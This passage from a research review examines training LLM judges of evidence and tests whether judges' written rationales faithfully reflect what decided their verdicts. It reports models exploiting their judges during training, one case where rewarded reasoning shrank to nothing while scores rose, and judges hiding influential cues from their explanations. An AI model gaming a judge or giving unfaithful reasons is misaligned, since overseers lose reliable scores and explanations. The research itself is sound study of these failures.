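If the 70 errors are instead the 70 refuting notices, every refuting notice in the student's training data has the wrong label. The student learns to label refuting evidence as insufficient and gets every such notice wrong. Labelling 10,000 items would not help, because the student would then train on 700 wrong examples instead of 70.

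The condition for averaging out errors is simplest for symmetric noise, where every item has the same chance *e* of receiving the wrong one of two labels. Let *η* be the true share of sufficient items within one kind of evidence. The share that the teacher labels "sufficient" is then

*q* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*η*

Subtracting one half from both sides gives *q* − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*η* − ½). As long as *e* is below one half, *q* and *η* are on the same side of one half, so the most common label is the right one. When *e* is exactly one half, the labels contain no information, and when it is higher, the student learns the reverse of the truth. With three labels, and errors split evenly between the two wrong ones, the most common label is right as long as *e* is below two thirds.

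Random errors still increase the amount of data a student needs. If the teacher is wrong 30% of the time and the student sees five examples of some kind of evidence, there is a 16% chance that most of them are mislabeled. With 25 examples, the chance is about 2%.

Real errors usually fall between the two extremes. If a teacher mislabels 40% of refuting notices, the right label is still the most common, and the student could get all of them right. At 60%, the student could get all of them wrong, which is worse than its teacher. This assumes that the student can tell refuting notices from other evidence and always picks the more likely label.

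A student's rate of agreement with its teacher does not show which kind of error occurred. A perfect student of the randomly mistaken teacher agrees with it on 93% of items. A student that copies the other teacher's failure on refuting notices, and makes its own mistakes on another 7% of items, also agrees with its teacher on 93% but is only 86% accurate. Only labels from another source can distinguish the two students.

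### A teacher's opinions

The most direct way to get labels is to have a stronger model generate them. For *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) collected 105,000 questions, along with answers from 11 open models. GPT-4 scored the answers in pairs and explained the scores. Zhu and colleagues then trained Vicuna models with 7 to 33 billion parameters on 100,000 of the judged questions. These judges grade the general quality of answers, not evidence, but they show what a model can learn from a stronger model's judgments.

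The largest student agreed with GPT-4 on 89% of validation pairs. On 999 other pairs that people had labelled, it agreed with the human label 75.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. A difference in prompts may explain part of this gap, because Zhu and colleagues took GPT-4's figure from an earlier paper.

Increasing the training data from 3,500 to 100,000 examples raised the largest model's agreement with GPT-4 from 85% to 90%. Higher agreement alone doesn't show that the model became a more accurate judge.

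One of GPT-4's systematic errors was position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Its verdict changed on 14% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. To keep students from learning this bias, Zhu and colleagues added copies of the training examples with the answers and their scores swapped. If GPT-4 had wrongly favoured an answer because it came first, the copy showed the same answer winning from second place, so the verdict was still wrong but position no longer predicted it.

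Swapping the order therefore makes a systematic error behave more like a random one. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same in both orders from 73% to 79%. The method works because Zhu and colleagues knew the error's pattern and could reverse it.

Zhu and colleagues could not remove gaps in GPT-4's knowledge this way. GPT-4's scores and verdicts changed on most examples when it was also given a reference answer, so many of the original labels probably depended on GPT-4's own knowledge. They therefore added reference answers to some of the training examples.

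JudgeLM's lead over GPT-4 is now mainly of historical interest. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the same GPT-4 judgements. It scored 73.6% on the human-labelled pairs, compared with 65.1% for the Vicuna model of the same size. DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, scored 78.7% with prompting alone. A model that outperforms the older model it was trained to imitate may still be worse than a newer model that only needs prompting.

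### Documents edited to fix the label

A developer can rely less on a teacher's opinion by constructing evidence whose label should be known in advance. *MiniCheck* (2024) does this to train small models that check whether a document supports a claim. In one of its two methods, the researchers start with a claim that a person wrote:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into simple facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined.
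3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences. It supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another version without one of the sentences. This version should not support the claim.

For the claim that the water plant reopened on Monday, the two sentences might be "Repairs ended on Sunday" and "The plant reopened the day after the repairs". Removing the second sentence leaves a document that no longer supports the claim. Both versions are about the same plant and repairs, so the student has to detect that the reopening date is missing.

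GPT-4's judgments still affect the labels. Before a document is accepted as unsupportive, GPT-4 checks that the remaining sentence and the claim's other facts do not establish the missing fact. The second method deletes sentences from real documents, and GPT-4 judges after each deletion whether a summary still follows. These checks are easier than judging a long document, but the labels would pass any consistent mistake in them on to the student model.

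The researchers combined 14,000 of these examples with 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset and trained MiniCheck-FT5, a model with 770 million parameters. Its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, and it cost less than one four-hundredth as much. When trained without the constructed examples, it scored 59.9%. Newer models, including the prompted Qwen3-30B that Ye and colleagues tested, have scored higher than both MiniCheck-FT5 and GPT-4.

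The automatic labels were less accurate than the way they were constructed suggests. Three of the researchers labelled 80 of the pairs independently, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final labels. The automatic labels matched these final labels 80% of the time for the first method and 78% for the second. Each figure comes from only 40 pairs, so the true accuracy could be ten points higher or lower. The labels the researchers gave individually, before the discussion, matched the final ones 85% of the time on average for the first method and 88% for the second.

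A fifth of the labels were therefore probably wrong, yet the student nearly matched GPT-4 on a test with human labels. This would be expected if the noise were symmetric, since 20% is far below one half. Many of the disputed pairs were also borderline. One claim, for example, was that a couple had married in Spean Bridge, while the document mentioned only that they lived there after the wedding. *MiniCheck* does not report whether the wrong labels were concentrated in particular kinds of evidence.

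MiniCheck, like the HoVer dataset, puts refuted and undecided claims under one label. A model trained on these labels to judge sufficiency would therefore get all 70 refuting notices wrong, however carefully GPT-4 had written the documents.

### Human labels with generated critiques

Human labels don't depend on a teacher model's opinion, but public datasets often contain only a verdict, with no explanation for the student model to learn from. In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a model to add the explanations. Their judge, FenCE, classifies a claim as supported by a document, contradicted by it or unverified.

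Llama-3-70B read each claim and document, wrote a critique and then gave a label. Xie and colleagues kept the critique and label as a training example only if the label matched the human one, which left 77% of the examples with critiques. They also had the model search for further documents about each claim and kept those for which its label again matched the original.

The student was Llama-3-8B, which the researchers tested on LLM-AggreFact:

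| Judge | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 66.4% |
| Trained on human labels only | 71.8% |
| Trained with critiques added | 73.7% |
| Trained with critiques and further documents | 74.7% |
| Llama-3-70B, which wrote the critiques | 72.6% |

The student model outperformed the larger model that had written its explanations. Most of its improvement over the untrained model came from human labels, which were also used to choose which critiques to keep.

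The filter also removed some human labeling errors. Some of the training datasets label a claim "factual" when the document supports only part of it. On one test dataset with many partly supported claims, training on the unfiltered labels lowered the score from 65.1% to 64.6%, while the full method raised it to 76.0%. Xie and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-70B could not justify many of the faulty labels, so the filter discarded them.

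The same filter discards examples that the person labeled correctly and the model labeled incorrectly. Suppose Llama-3-70B consistently misread refuting evidence. A student model trained on its labels would get 70 wrong ones, while a student trained on the filtered data would get no refuting notices. The second student would not learn the mistake directly, but it would also have no correctly labeled refuting notices to learn from.

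Xie and colleagues inspected 45 of the augmented examples and found 43 of the critiques accurate. They chose these from examples that had passed the filter, so the result doesn't show whether the discarded examples were mostly human errors or mostly model errors. Relabelling a sample of the discarded examples would show which.

### A model's own judgements on constructed pairs

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) used neither human labels nor a stronger judge in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. They started with questions users had asked a chatbot. A model answered each question, then wrote a related but different question and answered that one. The second answer should be a worse answer to the original question.

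For instance, the original question might be "When did the water plant reopen?" and the altered one "Why did the water plant close?" A clear account of a cracked pump would be a good answer to the altered question but a bad answer to the original. Asking directly for a bad answer worked less well, perhaps because the faults were too obvious. Judges trained on pairs made that way scored 80.7% on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs, compared with 83.8% for judges trained on pairs made with altered questions.

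The model being trained judged each pair up to 15 times, giving reasons each time. Wang and colleagues kept one judgement that chose the intended winner and discarded the pair if no judgement did. They trained Llama-3-70B on the judgements they kept, used the improved model to judge the pairs again, and repeated the process five times.

Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%, above the 87.0% that the same process achieved with human-labelled pairs. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences between chatbot answers, agreement with people rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. There was little room to improve, because people there agree with each other at most about 82% of the time. Even so, the contrast suggests that a judge's success on constructed differences is a poor guide to how much its agreement with people has improved.

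Constructed pairs can also teach too narrow a skill. A model trained on them could learn to spot answers to the wrong question but still miss a false number in an answer to the right one. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Training on constructed pairs raised accuracy by 25 points on RewardBench's difficult chat questions but by only 2.5 points on its reasoning questions, even though all the training questions came from a reasoning category. A single round of training on human-labelled pairs raised the reasoning score by 8 points.

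### Reinforcement learning on known verdicts

In the methods described so far, the student imitates example outputs. With reinforcement learning, it writes its own reasons and verdicts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Most of the judges below are trained with GRPO, which samples several judgements of the same item and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the judge a reward of 1 for choosing the better of two answers and 0 otherwise. Of its 22,000 pairs, 5,000 were answers to mathematics problems, where the worse answer reached the wrong result. The other 17,000 used altered questions, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. "Known verdict" is therefore accurate for less than a quarter of the data. The remaining verdicts are only as reliable as the assumption that the answer to the altered question is worse.

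Training raised the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs where one answer is objectively correct, as in mathematics and code, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on human preferences between chatbot answers. The pattern resembles the one on RewardBench and MT-Bench, and there may again be little room for improvement on the preferences, since the much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored only 68.0% on them.

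Position bias also remained after training. The 70-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict on about a fifth of pairs when the answers swapped places, although it had trained on both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded a smaller version only if it was right in both orders, which reduced the share of changed verdicts from 37% to 29% on the objective pairs. A version that scored each answer separately could not have position bias, but it gave both answers the same score in 9% of pairs.

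Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning without known verdicts. Their reward for JudgeLRM depends on agreement with the GPT-4 scores in JudgeLM's training data. The student gains 2 points for choosing the same winner and loses 1.5 for any other result, with smaller bonuses for matching GPT-4's scores and for preferring the winner by at least as much as GPT-4 did. The labels are thus the same opinions that JudgeLM copied, so the results show what changing only the training method can do:

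| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4's labels | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, imitation | 83.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 76.9% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation | 82.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 78.3% |

For the smaller model, replacing imitation with reinforcement learning raised agreement with people by seven points but barely changed agreement with GPT-4. A developer who measured only agreement with GPT-4 would have had little reason to choose the model that agreed more with people. The models trained by reinforcement learning may not have learned some of GPT-4's peculiarities, but the two measures come from different test sets, so the different questions could also explain the result.

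*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on verdicts as the dominant way to train judges that compare two answers. The reward usually depends only on the final verdict, so a judge that guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that reasons correctly.

*JURIST* (2026) trains judges of computer code and has a more reliable source of labels. Running each candidate program on test cases shows which one works, so no human labels or teacher model are needed. The remaining errors should come mainly from gaps in the tests. For example, if no test covers an empty input, a program that fails only on empty inputs is labeled as working. Evidence has no equivalent test, so developers keep returning to constructed documents.

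Scores on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges detect subtle errors and ignore style, have also risen. J1 scored 82.7% in 2025, and the judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, scored 90.8%. But the report notes that the comparison uses model-generated labels and that nobody has validated the judge against the preferences of people who use those languages. A high score of this kind could partly reflect errors that the judge shares with the labelling model.

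### How a judge's errors affect the models it trains

Developers also use judges to train other models. A model writes answers, the judge scores them, and reinforcement learning favours the answers with high scores. If the judge consistently overrates some kind of answer, the model can earn reward by writing more answers of that kind.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against ordinary judges kept getting higher scores from those judges as training continued, while their scores from a more trusted judge began to fall. Models trained against judges that reasoned before scoring also scored well with the trusted judge. In the Indian-language project, the judge never saw the model's hidden reasoning. When the researchers also rewarded short reasoning, the reasoning's average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the score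 the judge gave improved.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested how well a judge's error rate predicts the outcome of training in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained small Qwen3 models to answer medical, legal and financial questions, with different judges checking the answers against lists of criteria. Three frontier models supplied reference verdicts and also graded the trained models.

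Very inaccurate judges could harm the model being trained, but among the other judges, accuracy did not reliably predict how well the trained model performed. On difficult medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F₁ of about 0.76 with the reference verdicts. Training with Gemma as the judge gave one of the best results, while training with Qwen3 8B left the model worse than before training. Across all the tests, using Gemma 4 26B lowered performance by only about one percentage point compared with the best judge available, and its grading was 98.8% cheaper than the frontier models'.

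These results fit the theory that the pattern of errors matters as much as their number. When it trained the 8-billion-parameter student, the Qwen judge was training a copy of itself, so it may have approved the student's habitual mistakes. This explanation is untested because Plesner and colleagues did not examine which errors caused which outcomes. The frontier models could also share biases with the judges they were used to assess.

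### Preference leakage

Shared errors are hardest to notice when the judge evaluating a student model is related to the teacher model that produced the student's training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call the resulting bias "preference leakage" in a paper of the same name. The student picks up its teacher's style, and the related judge scores that style as if it were quality.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Each set of answers was used to train a separate copy of Mistral 7B and of Qwen2.5 14B. The three original models then judged head-to-head comparisons between the trained copies.

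The leakage score compares how often two judges pick the same student as the winner. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student in 60% of contests, and Gemini picks that student in 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. Li and colleagues calculate the same percentage for Gemini and its student, then average the two. A score of 0 means that, on balance, the judges do not favour their own students.

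For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. It fell as the judge became less closely related to the source of the training data:

| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The source had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Models from different series by the same company | 2.8% |

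The effect was almost absent when GPT-4o and Llama were paired with each other, with scores of −0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for the Qwen students. All the large scores came from pairs that included Gemini. The measure can only detect differences between two judges, so if GPT-4o and Llama both favoured the same style, their biases would cancel and the score would be near zero.

Style explains part of the leakage. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits but keep their meaning, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges seem not to recognise their own students' answers, since they did no better than guessing when asked to identify them, though a small trained classifier told the three students apart 82% of the time.

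In the main experiment, the student models learned from whole answers. Li and colleagues also tried using each teacher model only to choose the better of two answers, which is closer to labeling evidence, and the leakage score was then 5.2%. Leakage was also lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. Both results suggest that the effect would be smaller for sufficiency labels, but Li and colleagues didn't test any judgments of evidence.

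Telling the judge to avoid the bias did not reduce it. Li and colleagues used human-labelled pairs to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured related student models than other models. The gap was 17.8 percentage points with no remedy and 18.3 with a warning in the prompt. Adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3. A developer who trains a judge on one company's model can avoid most of the problem more simply by testing the judge against people's judgments, or at least against another company's model.

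### An experiment to separate copying from cleaning

None of these studies fully tests whether a model that judges evidence copies its teacher's errors. Xie and colleagues came close by scoring FenCE and its teacher, Llama-3-70B, on the same human labels from LLM-AggreFact. But FenCE had also learned from human labels. LLM-AggreFact also counts refuted claims as unsupported, so the results can't show how either model handles refuting evidence.

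A decisive experiment would train a student only on a teacher's sufficiency labels, then give new items to the teacher, the student and several people who cannot see the models' answers. Unlike the annotators for EASE, these people would need to follow a definition of sufficiency independent of the teacher's criteria. Researchers would report accuracy separately for evidence that supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is on topic but inconclusive.

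The results for refuting evidence might look like one of these:

| Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 99% | The teacher's errors were mostly random, and training averaged them out |
| 93% | 93%, with the same items wrong | The student copied a narrower pattern within the refuting evidence |
| 30% | 5% | The teacher's errors were systematic, and training exaggerated them |
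| 30% | 80% | The student relied on what it knew before this training |

The second row requires comparing individual errors. If the student mislabels 40% of the refuting items that the teacher mislabeled but only 5% of the other refuting items, it may be copying the teacher's errors, or those items may be difficult for any model. To check, the researchers could train a second student on human labels for the same training items. If the second student made the same mistakes, difficulty would be the better explanation.

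Two hundred refuting items would reveal a failure as large as those in the last two rows. Measuring how often the student repeats the teacher's individual mistakes would take more items. A teacher that is 93% accurate makes about 14 mistakes on 200 items, so people would have to label about 1,400 items to collect 100 of its mistakes.

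## Whether a judge's written reasons explain its verdict

Many trained judges learn to write a rationale with each verdict, and prompted judges write one if the prompt asks for it. Developers offer the rationale so that a person without time to read all the evidence can check the verdict by seeing whether the judge's reasons hold up. This works only if those reasons produced the verdict.

### Three properties of a rationale

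Researchers call a rationale faithful if it identifies what led the judge to its verdict. This is separate from whether the rationale reads well or describes the evidence accurately.

A judge's written reasons can be accurate but omit something that changed its verdict. Suppose a judge reads the official notice about the water plant and accepts the claim that the plant reopened on Monday. It writes, "The notice names the plant and gives a specific day for the reopening." This is true, but the prompt also included a statement that 92% of readers had found the notice helpful. Without that statement, the same judge answers "undecided".

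Checking the rationale against the notice would not reveal the problem. According to *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), the process behind a model's prediction is usually unknown, so researchers commonly change the input and watch how the prediction changes. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) instead compares the model's reasons with people's reasons. That comparison does not show how the model reached its verdict, because a model can reach it in another way and still give the same reasons as a person.

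A judge can also give a faithful rationale for a wrong verdict. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, one judge failed an agent's correct work, but it wrote that it was deferring to the expert's note, so a reader could see what had gone wrong.

### Changing a label and reading the reasons

The main test of whether a rationale is faithful is to change one thing in the input, see whether the verdict changes, and then check whether the rationale mentions the change. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) used an early version of this test, in which a helper model inserted words into the input to change another model's prediction. For up to 46% of items, the helper model found words that changed the prediction but did not appear in the explanation.

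*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to six prompted judges. Each judge chose the better of two texts and gave a brief reason. The prompt gave each text an invented label, such as "written recently (in 2025)" or "written a long time ago (in 1950)". The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories.

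They measured the shift in verdicts as a difference in percentage points. If a judge picks the first story in 65 of 100 pairs when that story has the "2025" label, and in 35 when the other story has it, the shift is 30 points. These are the results for the stories:

| Judge | Shift towards newer | Shift towards human over AI author | Shift towards educated author | Rationales mentioning education |
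|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 25 | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 | 5.5% |

The judges mentioned the other two labels even less often, in at most 5% of rationales. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found no mentions.

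A candid judge would need to mention the label only when the label decided its verdict. When a verdict changes after the swap, the label must have decided at least one of the two verdicts. A candid judge with a shift of 71 points would therefore mention the label in at least 35% of its rationales, but Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the stories' dates.

On factual questions, two judges mentioned the date more often, Gemma in 46% of its rationales and Qwen in 57%. Their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points, respectively. The date could be a fair reason to prefer one factual answer over another, since an explanation from 1950 may be outdated.

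The prompt made omissions more likely because it asked for only a brief explanation and, like the prompt for EASE's training labels, asked for the verdict before the reason. The judges are also old by now. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models acknowledged artificial cues, such as a professor's supposed opinion, in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for other models. Its own comparison suggests that reasoning models may be no more likely than other models to acknowledge biases they acquired in training, such as treating applicants differently by ethnicity. A judge's written reasons might therefore mention that it followed an expert's note but not that it preferred polished prose.

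Mentioning a label does not prove that it affected the verdict. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales on factual questions, although swapping that label shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that a model may repeat a hint in order to reject it, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. The test is most convincing when the verdicts shift a lot and the rationales almost never mention the cause.

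### New reasons for the same verdict

A label can also change a judge's reasons without changing its verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of their experiments, the judges compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither deserved to win. The researchers kept the texts fixed and varied the labels:

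- **Blind:** no labels.
- **True:** labels saying whether a language model or an older program wrote each summary.
- **Flipped:** the same labels, swapped.
- **Placebo:** a credible badge that carries no information.
- **Revealed after:** flipped labels first, then the true ones.

Even when the verdict stayed the same, the judges rewrote much of their explanations, though the size of this effect is uncertain. Tapwal and colleagues report a distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations, on a scale from 0 to 1. But by their formula, this would mean that the numerical representations of the two texts pointed in largely opposite directions, which would be odd for two explanations of the same verdict. Much of the rewriting did not follow the displayed labels. For three of the models, at most about 10% of the new explanations matched the label, compared with 43% for Mistral-7B.

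Verdicts were also unstable. After the researchers revealed the true labels, judges that had given a direct verdict changed it in 76% to 85% of cases. The researchers never asked for a second verdict without also providing labels, so some judges may have changed their verdicts because they were asked again.

Tapwal and colleagues then tried two ways of making judges reason before deciding. Telling them to work through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency barely helped, and 76% to 82% of verdicts still changed. In the other method, the judge wrote notes with supporting quotations, which were then locked, and scored the summaries using only those notes. This reduced the changes to between 5% and 22%. But judges using locked notes also called 82% to 94% of equivalent summaries a tie when they saw no labels. A tie is correct for equivalent summaries, but frequent ties also give a label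 fewer chances to change the winner. The method still needs to be tested on summaries that differ in quality.

Reasoning through criteria could even make explanations more likely to echo an irrelevant cue. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, 48% to 70% of the explanations from judges using the criteria echoed this cue, for example by praising length as detail, compared with 30% to 55% with direct verdicts and 15% to 26% with locked notes.

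Judges also sometimes contradict their own notes. In *Cherry-pick Override*, judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. When the evidence conflicted and a judge still chose a side, its own list often included evidence for the other side. This happened in 27 of 58 such cases for one open model, 13 of 37 for another, and more often for the other judges. The lists were useful to a reader, but they did not determine the verdict.

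### Removing a fact the verdict needs

The reverse test removes something that should affect the verdict. If a judge cites the notice as its reason for accepting the water-plant claim, deleting the notice should change the verdict to "not enough information". If the verdict stays the same, the judge must have had another basis for it.

In this test, Atanasova and colleagues took claims that three trained models had all judged correctly and deleted phrases or whole sentences from the evidence. Annotators then decided whether the remaining text was sufficient. They disagreed with the models in 430 of 1,000 cases where all three had classified the evidence as sufficient, but in only 28 of 1,000 where all three had classified it as insufficient. The models were therefore wrong far more often when they classified evidence as sufficient. These are not overall error rates, because the researchers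 chose equal numbers of each kind of case. Training on evidence with deletions raised BERT's F₁ on HoVer claims from 58 to 75.

These models wrote no rationales. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, moved the test closer to stated reasons by removing the sentences that the judge itself had cited. They then asked for a new verdict, removed any newly cited sentences, and repeated this for four rounds. Their measure of immediate sensitivity is

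IS = 1 − *a*₁ / *a*₀

where *a*₀ is the judge's accuracy with all the evidence and *a*₁ the share of verdicts that still match the original correct label after one removal. If that share falls from 80% to 20%, sensitivity is 75%. A judge that relied entirely on the cited sentences would score close to 100%.

| Judge, tested on FEVER | Accuracy | F₁ of its citations | Immediate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
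| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 87% | 72 | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 81% | 71 | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 83% | 62 | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training | 96% | 80 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also trained with evidence removed | 96% | 78 | 99% |

Ordinary training made Llama more accurate and better at citing the right sentences, but it also made its verdicts depend much less on those sentences. Some claims have other supporting sentences that a judge could fairly use instead. That probably explains only part of the result, because the trained model kept 89% of its original accuracy after four rounds of removing sentences.

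A more serious complication is that Deng and colleagues excluded claims labelled "not enough information", so ordinary training gave Llama no examples of that answer. The last model in the table learned exactly the behaviour that the test rewards. It kept most of its sensitivity on three datasets it had not trained on, scoring between 92% and 96%. On one of them, a set of climate claims, its accuracy with full evidence was 75%, compared with 84% after ordinary training.

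How researchers construct the insufficient evidence also affects what such a test can show, which is the main warning of *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), judges saw only evidence written for other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters still gave a definite verdict on 43 of 300 claims, and one with 27 billion did so on 21. These numbers may be low partly because evidence about something else is easy to recognise. Of the larger model's 21 verdicts, 17 were correct, which suggests it was using what it already knew.

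### Supplying a fact the judge called missing

A researcher can also add a fact instead of removing one. If a judge's stated reason for rejecting the water-plant claim is that the notice gives no day, adding the day should change the verdict. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with open models that chose between short profiles of films or people and listed a fact as missing from a profile they had rejected. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the fact.

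Rastogi added either the named fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the rejected profile. In tests of three models with four options, among items where only one of these additions made the model choose the edited profile, it was the named fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. The effect was not statistically significant with three other models, or when the original three had six options. Stated reasons seem to have had some influence on these models' choices, but the effect was hard to reproduce.

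The text under review can also omit a fact even when the evidence is complete. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave judges transcripts of medical consultations and clinical notes based on them. Each flawed note had a correct version. Across eight judge designs, the judge scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking each one against the note detected 25% to 37% of the notes with omissions, depending on the method. A rationale that calls a clinical note complete is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing.

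### Whether verdicts respond to the changes that matter

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often verdicts change when they should, as well as how well they resist irrelevant labels, because a judge that never changed its verdict would pass every test of resistance. Seven judges assessed whether claims went beyond their evidence. Three annotators decided which edits ought to matter, so that the test did not compare one model's verdict with another's.

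For example, suppose a notice says that the water plant may reopen on Monday. The claim "the plant may reopen on Monday" matches it. Deleting "may" makes the claim too strong, so the verdict should change. Rewriting the claim in a more formal style should not change the verdict.

| Edit to the claim | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Extend it to another field | Yes | 45% |
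| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 45% |
| Remove a stated condition | Yes | 38% |
| Add an intensifier | Yes | 24% |
| Remove a hedge | Yes | 21% |
| Reorder the clauses | No | 8% |
| Change the register | No | 5% |
| Change the format | No | 3% |

On average, the judges kept 94.5% of the verdicts they should have kept but changed only 31.9% of those they should have changed. All seven noticed increases in a claim's scope more often than increases in its stated confidence, by an average of 12 percentage points.

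The exact figures depend on how Chen and colleagues converted scores into verdicts. They asked each judge for a graded score and chose a cut-off that kept at least 90% of verdicts unchanged under the harmless edits. If removing a hedge lowered a score but did not move it below the cut-off, they counted no change. They tested scores, not rationales, but the results still give a reason to doubt some rationales. If a judge writes that it considered how cautiously a claim was worded, but removing the hedge leaves its verdict unchanged four times out of five, the wording probably had little influence on the verdict.

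### Bias in a judge's internal activations

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also look at its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, changed only the presentation of answers to 4,500 questions, for instance by adding that 87% of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful. Negative remarks like this lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points on a ten-point scale. GPT-4.1 was the least affected of seven judges, with an average drop of 0.36 points across all the negative changes, compared with 0.94 for Qwen3-14B.

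In three open models, the researchers compared the activations with and without each change and found a consistent direction of difference, *v*. They then altered the activations directly while the model was judging an answer:

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the original activation and *α* sets the size and sign of the change. Adding *v* lowered the scores of answers with no negative remark, and subtracting it brought biased scores back towards normal. A random vector of the same length had less than about a tenth of the effect, so the scores did not change merely because the model had been disturbed.

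The activations also helped predict which scores a negative change would lower. On three benchmarks that the researchers had not used to find the directions, a simple predictor that used the activations reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 0.5.

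These experiments show that the directions can control a judge's scores, but they do not prove that the judge normally uses them to reach its verdict, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same distinction. It demonstrates what researchers can read from a judge's activations and what can change its verdict, but not what the judge actually used to reach that verdict.

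Xu and colleagues' judges normally gave scores without written reasoning, so the experiment does not test rationales directly, but it suggests a way to test them. If a negative remark moves a judge's activations along the matching direction and lowers its score, the judge's rationale should mention the remark.

### Training on rationales

Wei and colleagues hoped that training EASE's judges on rationales would make the judges' own rationales faithful, but they did not test this. Xie and colleagues checked only whether the critiques in FenCE's training data were accurate. This section's experiments on labels, wording and activations used general-purpose models, so they cannot show what training on rationales would do.

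Deng and colleagues came closest to testing this when they trained judges to give a verdict along with the sentences that justified it. Ordinary training improved the citations but made the verdicts depend less on them. The verdicts depended on the cited sentences only when the training data also showed the judge what to do without that evidence. This suggests that better reasons are not necessarily more faithful, though the judge only cited sentences and did not explain its reasoning, and the lack of "not enough information" examples weakens the comparison.

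Two studies, neither of which tested judges, give mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes the written reasoning of general-purpose models more faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that the written steps of a DeepSeek model trained this way were necessary for its answers to mathematics problems 91% of the time, compared with 4% for another DeepSeek model. Models from two other companies did not fit this pattern. *RFEval* (2026) inserted flawed reasoning and checked whether a model's later steps and answer stayed consistent with each other. By that measure, adding reinforcement learning could make reasoning less faithful.

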